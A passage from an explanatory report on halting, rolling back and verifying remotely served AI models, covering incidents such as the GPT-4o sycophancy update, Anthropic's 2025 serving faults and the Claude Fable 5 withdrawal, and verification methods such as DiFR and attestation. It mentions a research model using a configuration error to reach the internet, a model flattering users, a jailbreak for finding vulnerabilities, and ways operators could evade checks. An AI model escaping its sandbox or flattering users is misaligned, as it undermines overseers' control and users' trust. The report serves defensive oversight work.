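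Permissions that expire are a possible compromise. Suppose each site has permission to run a model for ten minutes and renews it every minute. A control-plane failure of less than nine minutes then wouldn't interrupt service. A site that loses its connection just after a renewal can keep answering requests for at most ten minutes, which is 600,000 requests at 1,000 a second. The developer could set a shorter period for its most dangerous models and a longer one for the rest. A site kept off the network can't renew its permission remotely, so the permission would have to last from one visit to the next.

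OpenAI has paused research for much longer than any of these delays. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. Stopping the jobs may have taken seconds, but the company took 11 days to investigate and close the gap.

### Faults that looked like normal service

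Two cases from 2025 show how long a fault can last when the servers return no errors. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the response:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 April | The update reaches all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT |
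| 25 to 27 April | OpenAI watches early use and feedback |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts the rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The prompt change reduced much of the harm before any site had replaced its weights. OpenAI said the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Detecting the fault and deciding to act took longer than the rollback.

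OpenAI had used a comparison group before the release, but it didn't reveal the problem. The few users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the automated test results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A staged release only catches faults that the developer measures, and flattery may well raise user satisfaction scores.

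The second case had more to do with serving from many places. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and customers can also reach it through several clouds. In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped. Anthropic set them out in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025):

| Fault | Start | Requests affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers sent requests to servers set up for longer prompts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's service and Google Cloud by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September |
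| A wrong setting on Google's chips put stray characters into answers | 25 August | Some Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service | Rollback on 2 September |
| A compiler bug on Google's chips sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | 25 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests, on Anthropic's own service | Rollbacks from 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

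The misrouting began small and grew after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August. It also affected users unevenly, which the average of 16% does not show. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

Most of the harm occurred on platforms that got the fix before the last one did. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0005% on Google Cloud. The exposure sum counts requests, so comparing harm requires multiplying each term by the share of answers that the fault affects. A site that is slow to get the fix may therefore have less harm than a faster one if the fault affects a smaller share of its answers.

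These faults were harder to find because users complained of different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's engineers did not at first connect the complaints to any one cause. The company's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from freely reading conversations that users hadn't reported, so they had few examples to work from. These limits, which also slow abuse investigations, can therefore delay a rollback.

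In the Microsoft data, 96% of incidents stayed within one endpoint, so a fault usually had a clear location. (An endpoint is smaller than a region, so this doesn't show that only 4% of faults would cross regions.) Anthropic's faults depended instead on the type of chip and the routing rules. To find such a fault, a developer must be able to sort its records by hardware, software version and route as well as by region.

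### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A US government order caused the largest halt of 2026. Anthropic received the order, which required it to cut off all foreign nationals, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

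A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* confirms that users worldwide lost access that day. Anthropic has not published when the last site stopped, so outsiders cannot calculate the exposure or tell whether cloud platforms took longer to stop the model than Anthropic's own service did.

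The order depended on nationality and covered foreigners living in the United States, so closing the foreign regions would not have been enough. Network and billing addresses suggest where customers are, but not their citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to stop the models for Americans too. On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of US organisations that Anthropic could identify individually. A developer that wants to halt a model for only some customers has to collect the information needed to tell them apart beforehand.

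Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the halt, and to customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry a little later. During the halt, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming work more often than before. Changing a classifier is a quick response only when a suitable one already exists, and here Anthropic needed about two weeks to develop it.

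The halt may not have reduced the danger much. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the one working exploit in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government did not detail its concern in its letter. But if the tests were right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday evening could have switched to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was still serving.

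## Checking what remote sites run and report

A developer that orders a rollback usually relies on status messages from each site to learn whether it worked. Those messages can be wrong, for instance if a machine has restarted with an old copy of the safety classifier or a company serving the model has compressed it to save money. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that serve Kimi K2, a model whose weights anyone can download. On a rough measure of how the model called tools, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version.

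The developer has to check that a remote site runs the intended model and safeguards. It also has to check that the site's logs are complete, because a site can run the right model and still leave out part of its traffic.

### Test prompts in every region

The simplest check is to send test prompts to every region and compare the results. The developer tests the safeguards by sending harmful requests that an up-to-date classifier should block.

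A badly outdated classifier is easy to find this way. In the earlier example, a healthy site lets through 1% of harmful requests and an outdated one lets through 50%. If the developer sends 20 harmful prompts to each site and raises an alarm when three or more get through, a healthy site will set off a false alarm in about one test in 1,000, and an outdated site will go undetected in about one in 5,000. With 20 sites tested daily, the developer will get about one false alarm every seven weeks.

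The calculation assumes new prompts for each test. If the developer reuses 20 prompts, an operator can tune its filter to those and leave the rest of the traffic unprotected. Global routing also prevents the developer from choosing which site it tests, so the developer needs single-region addresses or direct access to each endpoint.

Test traffic should look like customers' traffic, since an operator that recognises the test account can route its requests to the best machines. This is difficult on a partner's cloud, because an account that sends harmful prompts without notice risks suspension. The developer therefore has to arrange the tests with the partner, which then knows which account to favour. One solution is to tell only the partner's compliance staff.

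### How many requests a test needs

Rare faults take many more requests. If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that n test requests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a fault that affects one request in 10,000, n is 29,956. If each answer has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the test costs about $150.

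The developer needs to send 30,000 requests to each region, though. If it spreads 30,000 requests evenly over 20 regions and only one region has the fault, that region gets 1,500 of them, and the chance of hitting the fault is about 14%. Sending the full 30,000 to every region takes 600,000 requests and costs $3,000.

The rule also assumes that each test request has an independent chance of hitting the fault. In Anthropic's misrouting fault of August 2025, a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. All 30,000 requests from a single test account could have gone to healthy servers, so testers should spread their requests across many accounts and connections. They also have to recognise the fault, which is easy if the server returns an error but hard if the answer is only slightly worse.

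### Why honest sites give different answers

The developer can't reliably check a remote site by running the same prompt at two sites and comparing the answers, because the answers can differ even when both sites run the same model. Chips round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the type of chip and with how many other requests the machine is processing. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even with random sampling turned off.

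*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often the number of requests in a batch changes the next token. In two small Llama models, the rate was between 0.32% and 0.59%, depending on the model and the type of question. At 0.5%, the chance that a 500-token answer matches exactly is

0.995^500 ≈ 8%

An exact comparison would therefore raise a false alarm for about 92% of honest answers of that length. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove much of this noise, but only between machines with the same chips and programs, so a developer that uses several kinds of chip needs a statistical test instead.

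### Comparing sets of answers

An early test of this kind was Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the site, and measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions where two of them have the same character or token. If both copies are the same model, answers from different copies should be as similar as answers from one copy:

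gap = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the site's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

The gap between the two sets of answers should be close to zero. To see whether a larger gap could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and measure the gap each time. The method needs only ordinary requests to the site. With about ten answers per prompt, it had a median 77% chance of detecting the changes that Gao and colleagues tried. In summer 2024, they also tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

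This approach accepts any answer the model might plausibly have given, so a dishonest operator can change a lot without making the overall pattern of answers look wrong.

### Replaying the random choices

DiFR, short for divergence from reference, leaves a site much less room to deviate undetected. A model gives every possible next token a score. The serving software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. It generates the noise from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same noise again. A verifier that knows the seed can work out almost exactly which token the site should have picked.

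The verifier needs the prompt, the answer, the seed, the sampling settings and its own trusted copy of the model. It reads the whole answer in one prefill pass and computes, for each token,

divergence = noisy score of the verifier's choice − noisy score of the site's choice

Suppose the verifier's best token scores 7.2. If the site picked the same token, the divergence is 0. If the site picked a token that scores 7.1, the divergence is 0.1, which rounding could easily cause. A token that scores 3.0 gives a divergence of 4.2, which is much harder to explain that way. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with the range that honest machines produce.

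Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. They ran the models correctly on different Nvidia GPUs and then deliberately introduced faults. More than 98% of tokens matched between correct runs.

| Fault | Tokens needed, 8-billion models | 30-billion model, mixed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100–500 | Detected within a few thousand |
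| Cache compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | Detected |
| Slightly too much randomness (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | A few thousand | Not reliably detected |
| One token in 100 picked at random from the two likeliest | A few thousand | Not reliably detected |

The last row resembles the 2025 compiler bug that made Claude drop the most likely token. A variant of the score that gives more weight to rare, large divergences performed well on both harder faults, so a developer should run more than one version. Running the verifier on the same type of GPU as the site also solved the problem. A developer with several kinds of chip should therefore keep a reference for each, although the experiments covered only two types of Nvidia GPU.

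The test can detect a fault that affects every answer from a few thousand tokens, or about ten answers. It adds almost no overhead for the site, and the verifier checks each answer in a single pass, at three to five times the speed of generating it. If the fault is on one machine in 10,000, however, the developer needs about 30,000 requests to reach that machine, and averaging the results across all of them would hide the fault.

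Karvonen and colleagues set their alarm so that at most 1% of honest batches triggered it. If a developer checked one batch a day from each of 20 regions, that could mean a false alarm every five days. Confirming each alarm with a second, independent batch would reduce false alarms to about one every 500 days.

A simpler test needs no seed and measures how unlikely the site's tokens are under the trusted model. For some faults it needs five to ten times as much text, and an operator can fool it. When the researchers compressed a model and adjusted its randomness until the test's average score looked normal, the simpler test did little better than chance, while DiFR still detected the change.

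In another version, the site sends a small summary of the numbers inside the model along with the text. Checking the summary can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it shows only that the right model has read the text, not that the model wrote it, so an operator could produce the answer another way and then run it through the right model.

All these tests need the weights, so a developer can use them to check a partner, but customers can't use them to check Claude or GPT. DiFR also needs the text of conversations to check real traffic, so where a customer has zero data retention, the developer has to rely on its own test prompts. The tests cover only the model, so a site with no working classifier or log would pass if its model gave the right answers.

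### Attestation

Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the software it has loaded, can also cover the classifier and logging software. The statement contains a hash of that software (a short code that changes if any byte changes), and the developer compares this hash with those of approved versions. The chip signs with a key that the manufacturer built in, and the statement includes a new random number from the developer for each check so that the operator can't replay an old one.

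If the statement covers the classifier, an outdated version always gives a different hash, so this test has no sampling error. Mistakes come from the list. During a staged release, the list has to include both the old and new versions, so a site that missed the update will pass until the developer removes the old one. The developer also has to publish new hashes before each update, or updated sites will fail.

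A site operator can get around attestation by sending requests to unattested machines. If a site has 100 attested machines and ten ordinary ones, the attestations don't cover traffic on the ten. One remedy is to encrypt each request so that only attested machines can read it, but then the gateway that decrypts and screens the request needs attestation too. A capable attacker may also steal the signing keys or tamper with the chip.

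Ansari expected attested inference to be two or three years from general use. As of May 2026, Google rented out machines that support attestation, and Nvidia documented the feature for its H100 and B200 GPUs, but none of the four providers he examined offered attestation through its model service. He expected certificates that tie each answer to a particular model and machine to be five to ten years away. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back, but outsiders can't use these signatures to check which model wrote an answer.

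A mathematical proof of the computation would remove the need to trust the chip, but producing one is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 800 seconds to prove each token from a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

### Comparing counts by region

To find out whether a site reports everything, the developer can compare counts from systems that should agree. Each answered request should appear in the billing records and have a classifier result. It should also leave a content log entry unless the customer has ZDR. Here is an invented day of traffic:

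| Region | Billed requests | Of these, ZDR | Classifier results | Content log entries | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 40,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 30,000,000 | None |
| Frankfurt | 20,000,000 | 12,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 7,600,000 | 400,000 entries missing |
| Tokyo | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 requests unchecked |
| Total | 70,000,000 | 32,000,000 | 69,000,000 | 37,600,000 | |

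Frankfurt has lost 5% of the entries it should have, and Tokyo's classifier has a fault. Tokyo's content log is correctly empty, because all its customers have ZDR. Requests around midnight, retries and cancelled answers can easily cause small differences in the worldwide total, so an alarm might be set at 2% of it. That alarm would miss both faults, because the total is only 1% short.

The totals can match even when there are errors. If the Frankfurt site writes 100,000 entries twice and loses 100,000 others, the count looks right. The developer can catch this by comparing request IDs, which can usually leave the region.

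The counts also have to come from systems that don't fail together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a joint failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside companies, to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant for internal use switched off the biological-weapons classifiers on all of this traffic, along with the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges.

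Comparing classifier results with log entries would not have revealed the gap, because both were missing. The developer would have needed a count from another source, such as the contractors' own platform. Sending test prompts through the public service would not have revealed the gap either, since the classifiers worked normally there.

The gap would also have been hard to see in a worldwide total. The 133 million exchanges over 11 months come to about 400,000 a day, or 0.05% of the traffic of a service that handles 864 million requests a day. But if the developer had sorted its counts by route, it would have seen no classifier results for the affected one. The gap had nothing to do with geography, but a new region with a wrong setting could go unnoticed in the same way.

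Anthropic could look for misuse afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts, which it would not have had under zero data retention (ZDR). It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

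The company's report describes another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, ran without the blocking biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned about the problem only after an outside tip, and then contained it within 90 minutes.

### Altered logs and silent sites

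Billing records provide a good independent count of requests because operators have to record each request to be paid for it. But an operator hiding traffic can also leave it out of the bill. The developer would then need a physical measure, such as electricity use, but Ansari found no provider that recorded energy use per request.

A tamper-evident log protects entries after the site has written them, but it doesn't help if the site never writes them. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The operator could hide a change by recomputing the whole chain, so the site should send its latest hash, which is only 32 bytes, to the developer every minute. The developer can then detect changes to any entry more than a minute old. To let the site delete text after 30 days without breaking the chain, the log can hold only a fingerprint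 of each conversation, of the same kind that would protect customer-held logs.

A site may also stop sending records. The developer will notice this at once at a busy site, but a gap can be normal at a quiet one. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). At two requests an hour, the developer has to wait 4.6 hours before the chance of a gap that long falls to one in 10,000. If the developer sends its own test request every minute, it can raise the alarm after five missed answers, however few customers the site has.

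Ranganathan and colleagues recommend alarm thresholds that adapt to the traffic at each endpoint, including quiet ones, to catch faults that cause no obvious failure. They also found that gaps in monitoring had let Microsoft's routers keep sending requests to engines that couldn't answer them.

### Ansari's rating of monitoring across data centres

One of Ansari's twenty mechanisms is monitoring across data centres, the region tracking mentioned earlier. He defines it as tracking where requests go and providing records for each region, so that no one can avoid one country's rules by moving traffic to another. He rates it "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider already uses the necessary technology. The monitoring may still be incomplete or easy to evade.

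His evidence from the four providers' documentation includes Anthropic's location setting and Google's logging on single-region addresses, both described earlier, and AWS's quotas and request logs by region. He found no monitoring across regions on OpenAI's standard service, and counted the company's data residency settings as the closest equivalent. He first writes that three providers offer the mechanism in part, but then bases the rating on infrastructure at all four.

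The documentation mostly describes what customers can see and set. It is weak evidence of what a provider's own abuse team can see, which may be much more, and it can't show whether any site's records are complete. Ansari also left out Azure because he considered it OpenAI's service with Microsoft's business controls added. That is a serious omission for this question because Microsoft, not OpenAI, monitors use there.

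The second rater's check of seven readiness ratings gives limited reassurance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two raters scored 0.74 with credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. The check did not cover how well each mechanism resists an adversary.

Ansari rated 17 of the twenty mechanisms inadequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. He rated the other three, attestation, signatures on tool calls, and rate limits, as partial. Most of the mechanisms depend on an honest operator, and a state with its own machines can switch them off. He reached this conclusion by reasoning, not experiment, but it is hard to dispute. The partial ratings are less convincing. Ansari argues that a state would still have to cross a commercial platform's boundary to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough machines of its own would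 not have to. He also rated attestation as if providers had already built it into their model services.

### How much outsiders can judge

Outsiders judging a developer's monitoring depend heavily on what the developer shows them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that disclosed the contractor case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed none.

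Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

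The monitoring reviewed mostly covers Anthropic's own use of its models, so the review doesn't show how well the company monitors customers in Frankfurt or Tokyo. But it suggests that public documents can make monitoring look better than it is, and outsiders get almost everything they know about regional monitoring from such documents.

Reviewers can get better access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. The review covered AI systems that speed up AI research. A similar review of regional monitoring would need each region's billing, classifier and log counts, and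 permission to send test prompts without warning the sites.
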